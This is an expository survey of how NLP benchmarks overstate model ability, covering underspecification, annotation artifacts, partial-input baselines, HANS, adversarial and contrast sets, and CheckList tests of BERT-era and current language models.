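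It is not fully clear why years of reusing test sets did so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) recounts an earlier proposal by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that researchers are safer if they check only whether a model beats the previous best, because they then get less information from the test. The paper adds that models tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand similar models have fewer chances to get lucky than a thousand unrelated ones.

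These replications are relevant to step 5 of the argument, which blames fixed test sets. On SQuAD, at least, models got nearly the same scores on new questions written in the same way, so reuse of the original test set had not inflated scores much. The new questions would also have preserved any shortcuts that the writing procedure creates.

### Equal scores from the same training

The same training procedure could even produce both the competent model and the shortcut model from the earlier example. Fine-tuning involves chance, because the added output layer starts with random weights and the training items come in random order. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned one pretrained BERT model 100 times on MNLI, the largest of GLUE's inference tasks, varying only these two things.

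All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's development set, which the researchers had kept out of training. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the items. The researchers then ran the copies on HANS, a challenge set (a test set written to probe one suspected weakness) that tests whether a model uses sentence structure. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps of this kind, where guessing would score 50 percent, the worst copy scored 0 percent and the best 66.2 percent. On another kind of item, with phrases such as "the judge behind the manager", accuracy ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

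The weighted sum explains how such a large difference could barely affect MNLI accuracy. If swapped sentences made up 5 percent of MNLI's items, a 66-point difference on them would shift the total by 3.3 points, all else being equal. The copies differed by at most 1.2 points overall, so such items probably make up much less than 5 percent. Some errors did not depend on chance, though. When the premise was a passive sentence, such as "The student was stopped by the doctor", and the hypothesis reversed the roles, no copy scored above 4 percent.

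Later work suggests that the copies had settled on distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found the copies that did relatively well on overlapping words and the copies that failed in two separate low-error basins of the loss landscape, a map of how a model's training error changes with its weights.

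D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. This matters when those models behave differently on data from other sources, because a developer who looks only at held-out accuracy has no basis for choosing between them.

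The researchers distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict, in which using a shortcut gives higher held-out accuracy than doing the task properly. In a structural conflict, training for accuracy favours the shortcut, and two identically trained models should have the same defects. Under underspecification, a model without the shortcut can score just as well, so training runs may differ in whether they learn it. A developer may therefore be able to remove the defect without lowering held-out accuracy, but needs some other test to find it.

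D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in language models by pretraining BERT five times from different random starting points and fine-tuning each version 20 times. The resulting 100 models scored within a point of each other on each of MNLI's two test sets. Their scores on HANS and other stress tests varied widely, and MNLI accuracy poorly predicted which models would do well. The random starting point of pretraining also affected these scores, which McCoy and colleagues had suspected but not tested.

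A second experiment used STS-B, the GLUE task of rating how similar two sentences are. The 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. D'Amour and colleagues then measured whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. They correlated the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, and it had little relation to accuracy on the task.

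Some variation between runs is only noise from a small test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences in accuracy by fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on MRPC, GLUE's test of whether two news sentences mean the same thing. For the smaller version of BERT, accuracy on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger version, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of the variation was real. Noise that small cannot explain swings of 60 or 70 points on HANS.

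### The case against same-source testing

In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Tal Linzen (2020) criticised the usual routine of pretraining a model on any amount of text, fine-tuning it on a benchmark's training set and testing it on items from the same source. When researchers split one dataset at random, any pattern in the training set will also hold, approximately, in the test set. A system therefore gets credit for learning the pattern whether it is a fact about English or a habit of the crowdworkers who wrote the items.

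Linzen also objected that leaderboards ignored how much text each system was trained on. By his estimate, T5, the Google model that led SuperGLUE at the time, was trained on about 130 billion words, roughly 40 times as many as BERT. A person can expect to encounter fewer than 100 million before adulthood. Ranking systems only by final accuracy disadvantages those that learn efficiently from less text. This objection depends on Linzen's goal, a machine that learns and generalises language as people do. An engineer who wants a working system may not care how much text it was trained on.

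Linzen proposed a leaderboard for which experts would write controlled test items showing how a reader should handle a given construction. Developers would train their systems on the task using a separate dataset and never fine-tune on the benchmark, so that the systems could not learn its accidental patterns. All entrants would pretrain on the same moderately sized collections of text, and the leaderboard would break down results by linguistic phenomenon. Linzen distinguished these tests, which would describe correct behaviour without reference to any model, from adversarial tests, which are designed to find a particular model's weak points.

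The advice against fine-tuning on the benchmark has some later support. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues compared over 350 models on 16 question-answering datasets in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. In many cases, a model's accuracy on new sources depended only on its accuracy on the original source. But models given only instructions, or a few examples in the prompt, held up better on new sources than fine-tuned models.

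Bowman and Dahl accept that high-scoring systems fail on simple cases, but think tests drawn from the same source as the training data can be repaired. They ask for items that cover the full range of language in the chosen domain, reliable labels, enough items to detect real differences, and incentives against social bias. If a benchmark has few enough accidental patterns, a system can come close to human scores only by having the intended skill. They also worry that experts writing the items will favour constructions that linguists already study, which would skew the mix of items in another way.

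Accuracy on rare constructions is hard to measure. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring accuracy on one construction to within 5 points takes about 740 items that contain it. If one in a thousand items in the source contains the construction, a random sample would need about 740,000 items to include that many. An expert could write the 740 items directly, but would first have to suspect that the construction was a problem.

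## Shortcuts in the data

One way to find likely shortcuts is to look at how people wrote the items. For SNLI and MNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the three hypotheses written for one SNLI premise, the photo caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

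| Label | Hypothesis | How the worker made it |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Replaced details with something vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Added a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Added a negation |

Each of these items is fine on its own, and the problem appears only across SNLI's full set of at least half a million pairs, because workers kept reusing the same quick methods. The resulting patterns are called annotation artifacts, shortcuts that annotators' writing habits leave in the data.

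The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailed hypothesis and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as a neutral one. In the dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most typical of entailment, and purpose clauses were a sign of neutral hypotheses. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with five words or fewer were entailments and about half of those with at least twelve were neutral.

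Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, measured how strongly a single word gives away a label:

$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{word}, \text{label})}{\text{count}(\text{word})}$$

With three equally common labels, an uninformative word would score about 0.33 for each. In the SNLI counts, "nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction and "sleeping" scored 0.88, since being asleep rules out almost any activity shown in a photo.

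### Tests with part of the input missing

If the cues are strong enough, a program should be able to guess the label without seeing the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using words and pairs of neighbouring words. It got 67.0 percent of SNLI's test items right, compared with 34.3 percent for always giving the most common label. On MNLI it got 53.9 percent right, compared with 35.4 percent.

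Poliak and colleagues tested a neural network that was given only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets. On six, it beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The largest gains over that baseline were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written for the dataset. On three of the five datasets where people had only labelled existing pairs, the network did no better than the baseline. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on items that language models wrote, so replacing human writers with language models does not remove the problem.

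A high hypothesis-only score can also come from knowledge of the world rather than from an artifact. On one dataset, which asks about the properties of things in a sentence, the network scored 86.6 percent, while the best published system scored 80.6. Many of the dataset's hypotheses were statements such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge without a premise, although doing so defeats the purpose of the test.

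In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran similar tests on question answering, training models on data with either the questions shuffled or the passages scrambled. In one benchmark, models must fill in a missing word after reading 20 sentences of a children's book. When the word was a preposition, a model without the passage scored 56.9 percent, while the same design with the passage scored 55.2. On one of the 20 artificial tasks in the bAbI benchmark, a model given only the question scored 91 percent, while the full model scored 93.

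SQuAD was much harder to answer from only part of the input. The full model's F1 was 79.1, but it fell to 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. The SQuAD scores behind the "human parity" headlines may have had other problems, but systems did not reach them by ignoring the passage or the question.

A dataset can pass these tests and still contain shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that only the combination revealed the label. A model given both sentences could score 100 percent without understanding either, and testing a model on one sentence alone would not detect the shortcut.

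They also found a natural example in SNLI. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1 percent. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6, so the extra word solved 15 percent of the items the first classifier had missed. In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children in SNLI's captions tend to smile at cameras.

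### Whether models used the cues

If a classifier succeeds when trained only on the hypothesis, the data contain a shortcut. The model whose benchmark score is in doubt was trained on both the premise and the hypothesis, so it could have learned the shortcut, the intended skill or some mixture of the two.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "Easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full model they tested scored 93.4 percent on SNLI's Easy items and 72.7 percent on its Hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily" on artifacts. The difference in scores fits that conclusion but does not prove it, because the Easy items may be easier for other reasons, and the researchers did not measure how well people did on each set. The 72.7 percent also counts against the view that the model relied only on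 the artifacts the classifier used. The classifier got every Hard item wrong by definition, so the full model must have used something else on most of them.

Better evidence comes from items where the cue points to the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built the HANS challenge set to include such items. They suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever a hypothesis reused words from its premise. They tested three versions of this rule, each with 5,000 items on which it gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. The table shows BERT's accuracy on HANS after fine-tuning on MNLI, where it scored 84 percent. Random guessing on HANS would score 50 percent.

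| The rule says "entailment" if the hypothesis is | Item on which the rule fails | Score where the rule works | Score where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95 | 16 |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99 | 4 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98 | 16 |

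Crowdworkers also made mistakes on HANS, but unlike the models, they were about equally accurate whether the right answer was "entailment" or not. They averaged 76 percent, after McCoy and colleagues had excluded more than half of them for failing simple control items. Three linguists averaged 97 percent.

Few items in the MNLI training set contradicted the rule. Among training items whose hypothesis used only words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 labeled "entailment" and 261 labeled otherwise. When they added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, BERT scored close to 100 percent on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent. BERT had therefore been capable of learning the distinction, but some of the gain was specific to the sentence patterns in the added items, since it still failed on some patterns that the researchers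 had held back.

By those counts, such items make up only about 0.6 percent of MNLI's training set. If the test set is similar, the strict form of the rule could not have raised scores by much. A looser tendency to treat overlap as a sign of entailment might have, but HANS does not measure that.

HANS has another gap as a test of use. All its items have complete overlap, so a model could fail by answering "entailment" to short, formulaic sentences in general. Copies of BERT that Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, fine-tuned on MNLI gave that answer to 94.7 percent of HANS items. (GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored 82 percent on the set.)

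In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained Meta's language model Llama 2 on machine-written items chosen so that complete overlap always meant "entailment". Its accuracy on the HANS items that break the overlap rule fell towards zero. Machine-written items not selected in this way did not consistently have this effect. The comparison shows that a model will learn the rule when its training data follow it, but it does not show how much any earlier model relied on the rule.

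### Reversing the answer while keeping the cue

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a benchmark in which a system has to complete an argument. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The system must pick the warrant, the unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim, from two options. The right answer is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. BERT's best run scored 77 percent, three points below people without training in the task.

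Niven and Kao suspected cue words, especially "not". They defined a word's coverage $\xi$ as the share of items in which it appears in just one of the two warrants, and its productivity $\pi$ as the share of those items in which that warrant is the right one. A system that follows the word where it can and guesses elsewhere would be expected to score

$$\xi\pi + \frac{1-\xi}{2}$$

Over the whole dataset, "not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61, so a model that relied on this cue alone and guessed where it didn't apply would be right 57 percent of the time. In the test set alone, coverage is 0.77 and productivity is 0.52, and the same strategy would score less than 52 percent. Yet BERT scored up to 71 percent on the test set from the warrants alone, so it must have used many subtler cues as well.

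"Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments" (2019) argued that shortcuts explained all of BERT's 77 percent accuracy at choosing which of two warrants connects a reason to a claim. BERT scored 71 percent when it saw only the warrants. Adding the reason gained four points and adding the claim gained two, which together make up the difference. This sum is shaky because it combines the best of 20 runs in each condition. In the median run, adding either one made BERT worse.

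Their other test is much more convincing. They added a copy of each test item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became the right one. For example, the claim "Google is a harmful monopoly" needs the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. Every warrant is then right once and wrong once, so a system that chooses by the wording of the warrants scores 50 percent. BERT, trained on the original data, averaged 50 percent and reached 53 at best. Its choices had not depended on the claim. This is strong evidence that BERT used cues in the warrants' wording, though the dataset was small, with 1,210 training items.

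The same approach gave a more favourable result on SNLI. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose items whose labels a model could guess from cues, then rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. Changing her location in the premise from a green field to the Sahara turns a contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would get every edited item wrong. RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, got about 73 percent right, compared with 91 percent on the ordinary test set. It did worst, at 42 percent, when the edit turned a neutral item into an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger accept that artifacts sometimes mislead models, but treat partial-input tests as a warning, not proof, that a model is ignoring the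 premise.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of check in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They took items that a model had labelled as entailment or contradiction and replaced each premise with one from another item chosen at random. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the model should switch to "neutral". Deleting the premise would be harder to interpret, because a model may behave oddly on an incomplete item.

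When given a new premise that did not support their original label, models fine-tuned on MNLI changed their answers only 47 to 82 percent of the time. The cases where they kept the label are direct evidence that they were relying on the hypothesis. On RTE and SQuAD 2.0, models changed their answers at least 97 percent of the time, even though part of the input alone was highly predictive on SQuAD 2.0. The strength of a cue in a dataset is thus a poor guide to how much models use it.

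Elazar and colleagues also retrained one model, T5, with mismatched pairs labelled "neutral". The share of answers it changed rose from 71.5 to 99.7 percent, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 89.3 percent. Passing this test does not rule out every shortcut. A model that follows the word-overlap rule would also pass, because random pairs share few words.

### Current models with words removed

Most current language models answer NLI questions from instructions, without fine-tuning on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested whether such models could still exploit the dataset's cues. They ran eight large language models and several fine-tuned BERT-type models on damaged test items, either removing every word of one class, such as nouns or verbs, or shuffling the word order. Without nouns, "The doctor visited the lawyer" becomes "The visited the".

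To compare models with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one retained:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on intact items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on damaged ones and $c$ the score from guessing. A model whose score doesn't drop has an $R$ of 100, and one that drops to chance has an $R$ of 0. RoBERTa scored 87.8 percent on intact MNLI items and 72.8 percent with the nouns removed. Guessing would score 33.3 percent, so $R$ is 39.5 divided by 54.5, or about 72 percent.

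Some models also tend to give damaged items the same answer. With the nouns removed from MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 87 percent of them the same label. Where a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this by subtracting each answer's average score before choosing the highest. The correction raised DeepSeek's $R$ from 22 to 49.

The table gives $R$ without nouns on MNLI and on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models.

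| System | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons before answering) | 43 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models.

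MNLI is old and widely copied, so contamination could explain these results. A model might recognise an item from its training data even with the nouns missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked for this. They hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to supply it, and it succeeded about as often on ANLI as on MNLI. They also measured the probability that two of the models assigned to the rarest words in each item. The larger OLMo model gave the highest probabilities to text from ANLI, not MNLI.

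The third check was the most direct, because OLMo's developers publish its training data. The researchers searched an earlier version of that data for 13-word sequences from the test items. They found 72 percent of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21 percent of MNLI's, the opposite of the pattern expected from memorisation. They rarely found long hypotheses from either dataset. They also compared items whose premises they had found with the rest, in 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of damage. Only seven differences were statistically clear, and they went in both directions. A search for exact matches would miss paraphrased copies, so the models may still have seen some of the tests, but these results are evidence against memorisation as the main explanation.

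To settle the question, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models outside the study wrote the hypotheses for 316 of them, 168 in the style of MNLI and 148 under instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items paired old and new versions of Wikipedia sentences. Volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only those on which the labels agreed.

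No model could have memorised these items, yet with the nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the cue-free ones (37 to 57 percent). The researchers then kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed "not" and "never" as well as function words such as "no" and "because". This reversed the advantage, with the seven models tested this way keeping 42 to 59 percent on the MNLI-style items and 62 to 74 percent on the cue-free ones. Reliance on small, telltale words can explain this pattern, whereas memorisation cannot. However, the two sets also differ in other ways, including the length of the hypotheses, and most items had only one annotator.

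Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, did not show the usual gap between MNLI and ANLI. It kept 43 percent on MNLI and 38 percent on ANLI. This is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because it comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, without the correction for answer bias. The cues still affected Grok, which kept 50 percent on the new MNLI-style items and 42 percent on the cue-free ones.

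A model that still scores well without the evidence passage may not be relying on shortcuts. On yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, five models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance with no passage. The researchers found no useful cues in the questions and think the models had mostly learned the answers beforehand.

The word-removal experiments show that models use cues when little else is left in the item, but not that they need the cues when the whole text is there. On the intact new items, the eight language models scored 98 to 100 percent in the MNLI style and 93 to 98 percent without the cues, and no model lost more than five points. These items were easier than MNLI's own, so the cues may matter more on harder items.

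## Brittleness and the tests that reveal it

People can't make sense of an item once its nouns are removed. To test whether a model follows text that people can follow, researchers instead make a small edit to an intact item and check whether the model's answer responds as a reader's would. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) calls a model oversensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning has stayed the same, and overstable if it keeps its answer when the meaning has changed.

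A test for one of these failures can miss the other. A program that labels every film review "positive" is never oversensitive but is completely overstable, because no edit can change its answer.

The models in these experiments date from 2021 or earlier, so the results describe the kind of system that set the SQuAD and GLUE records, not current systems.

### Misleading sentences in SQuAD passages

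Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of each SQuAD passage and left the questions and answers unchanged. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a combination of several BiDAF models correctly answered "John Elway" from the original passage. After the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system answered "Jeff Dean".

To draft these sentences, a program swapped names, numbers and adjectives in the question for similar or opposite ones, chose a fake answer of the right type, and used about 50 grammar rules to turn the altered question and fake answer into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed sentences that contradicted the right answer. This left up to five sentences per question. One version of the test added one of these at random, and the other added whichever one led the model to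 its worst answer. The table gives F1 scores on 1,000 questions.

| | Original passage | Random added sentence | Worst added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People (majority of three) | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

People lost 13 points in the last column, mostly because anyone given five chances to make a mistake will sometimes make one. Only 27.3 percent of their wrong answers there came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6 percent for the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely. The comparison is fairer with the random sentence, which lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the models' by about 29.

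Jia and Liang attributed the models' mistake to overstability, although it looks like oversensitivity because the models changed their answers when the right answer stayed the same. The models missed the difference in meaning between the question and the added sentence, treating a sentence about number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV as if it were about a 38-year-old in Super Bowl XXXIII. They also answered correctly despite the added sentence more often when the original passage repeated a run of words from the question, as one would expect of systems that match words.

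### Rewrites that should not matter

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested oversensitivity more directly. Its benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test items for five GLUE tasks. Most are GLUE items that a program has altered with typos, synonyms, new syntax or irrelevant additions such as a web address. In one item, a line from a film review, changing "bubble" to "bybble" turned a model's verdict from positive to negative. About 15 percent of the items come from handmade challenge sets instead.

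| Model | Average on the five GLUE tasks | Average on AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 |

These drops do not measure how often a typo makes a model fail. For the word-level edits, the researchers kept only those that fooled a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a combination of RoBERTa models, so a very low score for BERT was almost guaranteed. They did not use ELECTRA to select the edits, but it still lost 51 points.

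A more basic objection is that many rewrites change the meaning. Wang, Xu and colleagues had five workers label each automatic rewrite that survived the earlier filters, and kept it only if at least four chose the original label. They state in their abstract that around 90 percent of the generated items changed the meaning or misled people too. In their breakdown of the word-level attacks, people rejected a smaller share, between 53 and 71 percent of the items they saw, depending on the task. Automatic filters had already removed most of the word-level items because the edits failed to fool the other models or altered too many words.

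Some unedited items would have failed the same check, since individual workers matched GLUE's official labels only 80 to 89 percent of the time. Counting every successful attack as a model failure will still exaggerate brittleness.

Bad items also got through. In one pair of Quora questions, the first asked whether a person can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and the second asked the same about 24, and the pair was labeled "not equivalent". The rewrite changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now ask the same thing, but the label stayed the same, so a model that classifies them as equivalent loses a point.

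AdvGLUE's human scores, between 85 and 92 percent, don't show how hard the items are for people. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the label of one randomly chosen worker out of five with the majority label. They kept only items on which at least four workers agreed, so the expected score could not fall below 80 percent, however confusing the items were to other readers.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked people whether rewrites had preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Rewrites from two leading synonym-swapping programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One rewrite turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model's classification changed from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new phrase is negative.

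When Morris and colleagues tightened the rules of one program that alters text to fool models, so that its changes better preserved meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 20. Some of the remaining failures came from trivial changes. BERT classified "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but gave it a different label when "film" became "films".

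The best source for human scores on such rewrites is *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which surveyed 378 adults on reviews altered by nine attack programs. People gave the original label to 71.9 percent of the altered texts and 88.8 percent of the unaltered ones. For two of the programs, the figure was 55.4 percent, which is close to chance. Four others caused no statistically clear drop.

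The argument's second step, that small rewrites do not mislead a competent reader, therefore holds for only some rewriting methods. People were still misled far less often than the attacked models, which had got every altered text wrong because Dyrmishi and colleagues used only successful attacks.

### Edits that change the right answer

Testing for overstability requires edits that should change the answer. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that dataset makers edit some of their own test items in this way. A contrast set is a test item plus small edits of it, most of which change the right answer. In one pair, an astronaut "followed a normal progression once she was picked" by NASA, and the edit replaces "once" with "before", which reverses the order of events. Most of the wording stays the same, so a shortcut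 that relied on it now gives the wrong answer.

Researchers who knew the data well wrote contrast sets for ten datasets by editing items from the original tests. They did not look at a model's answers as they wrote, to avoid tailoring the edits to one model. On every dataset, a model at or near the state of the art scored lower on the edited items than on the original test, by 4.6 to 25.7 points.

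Gardner and colleagues also measured contrast consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. This is a demanding measure. If a model is right on a share $a$ of single items and its errors are independent of each other, it gets all of a $k$-item set right with probability

$$a^k$$

If its mistakes are independent, a model that is right on 80 percent of items would get all four items in a set right only $0.8^4$, or 41 percent, of the time. Consistency below what the single-item scores predict is a sign of overstability. In the extreme case, a model that never changes its answer gets one item right in every pair whose correct answers differ, so it scores 50 percent on single items and zero on consistency.

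Five of the ten datasets have sets of exactly two items, which makes the comparison easy. In the table, "predicted" is the product of the model's two single-item scores. Gardner and colleagues tested people on single items only, so the last column gives the range of consistency possible given those scores. For example, if people get 94.3 percent of originals and 93.9 percent of edits right, they must get both right in 88.2 to 93.9 percent of pairs.

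| Dataset | Original items | Edited items | Predicted consistency | Actual consistency | People's possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 88.2–93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM (for or against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 81.8–90.3 |
| ROPES (applying a passage to a situation) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.5 | 17.6 | 49.0–73.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | not measured |
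| English parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 29.8 | 17.3 | not measured |

The prediction is rough because it assumes that the models did as well on the originals chosen for editing as on the whole original test. On four of the datasets, the actual figure is close to the prediction or a little above it, so the models' low consistency on those datasets adds nothing to the single-item scores.

Parsing is the exception. The parser had to determine, for instance, whether a phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks", as in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", or to "demanded", as in "They demanded talks with great urgency". Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser nearly always chose based on the three words "demanded talks with", without using the words that followed. The shortfall of more than 12 points fits that explanation and is hard to attribute to chance, even with only 150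 pairs.

Errors can also cluster in a way that raises consistency. The BoolQ contrast sets average almost six items, so independent errors would give a consistency of about 17 percent. The model scored 59 percent, so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the sets. With only 70 sets, the standard error of the model's score is about 6 points.

The comparison with people is better evidence of brittleness than consistency alone. The researchers tested themselves on four datasets, using edits that others had written, and lost between 0.4 and 6.8 points. On film reviews they lost 0.4 points, while BERT lost 9.6. On PERSPECTRUM, the model lost 4.6 points and people lost 1.2, a small difference given that the human test may have had as few as 100 pairs. People lost the most, 6.8 points, on Quoref, a reading test, so some of the model's 15-point drop there may reflect harder items.

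Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers revise film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs so that a different label applied, changing no more than they had to. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

An older type of neural network, trained on 1,707 original reviews, scored 79.3 percent on original test reviews and 55.7 on revised ones. BERT, trained on the same reviews, fell only from 87.4 to 82.2. BERT did much worse on SNLI, even when trained on the full dataset.

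| SNLI test items | BERT | Network that sees only the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4 | 69.0 |
| Revised hypothesis | 74.3 | 53.2 |
| Revised premise | 54.3 | 15.4 |

Revising the premise makes the cues in the hypothesis point to the wrong answer, as in Srikanth and Rudinger's later test of RoBERTa. BERT's 36-point drop suggests that it relied on those cues, but it still scored far above the network given only the hypothesis, so it was also using the premise.

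But the revised items have their own patterns. The older network, trained only on revised reviews, scored 89.1 percent on revised test reviews and 62.5 on original ones. Part of any drop may therefore come from the editors' habits rather than overstability. Kaushik and colleagues had three workers check the label of each revised SNLI pair and discarded about 9 percent of the data, but this check does not give a human score to compare with BERT's 54.3.

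### Checklists of simple skills

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the software engineering practice of testing each function of a program separately. Their method, CheckList, lists skills such as handling negation or the order of events, and tests each with up to three types of item. Invariance tests make edits that should not change the answer, so they detect oversensitivity. Directional tests make edits that should change the answer in a known direction, so they detect overstability. Minimum functionality tests are simple new items, usually made by filling in a template.

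The table shows results on QQP, the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Both models scored about 91 percent on the ordinary test, above the human baseline.

| Test | Right response | BERT's failures (%) | RoBERTa's failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a person's name in both questions | Keep the answer | 11.8 | 9.4 |
| Change a name in one question only | "Different" | 35.1 | 30.1 |
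| Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm? / before 10pm? | "Different" | 98.0 | 34.4 |
| What was someone's life like before / after becoming an agent? | "Different" | 100.0 | 0.0 |

When the edits involved names, the models were about three times as likely to miss a change that mattered as to react to one that did not. Both tests edit real questions, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that overstability was the bigger problem here.

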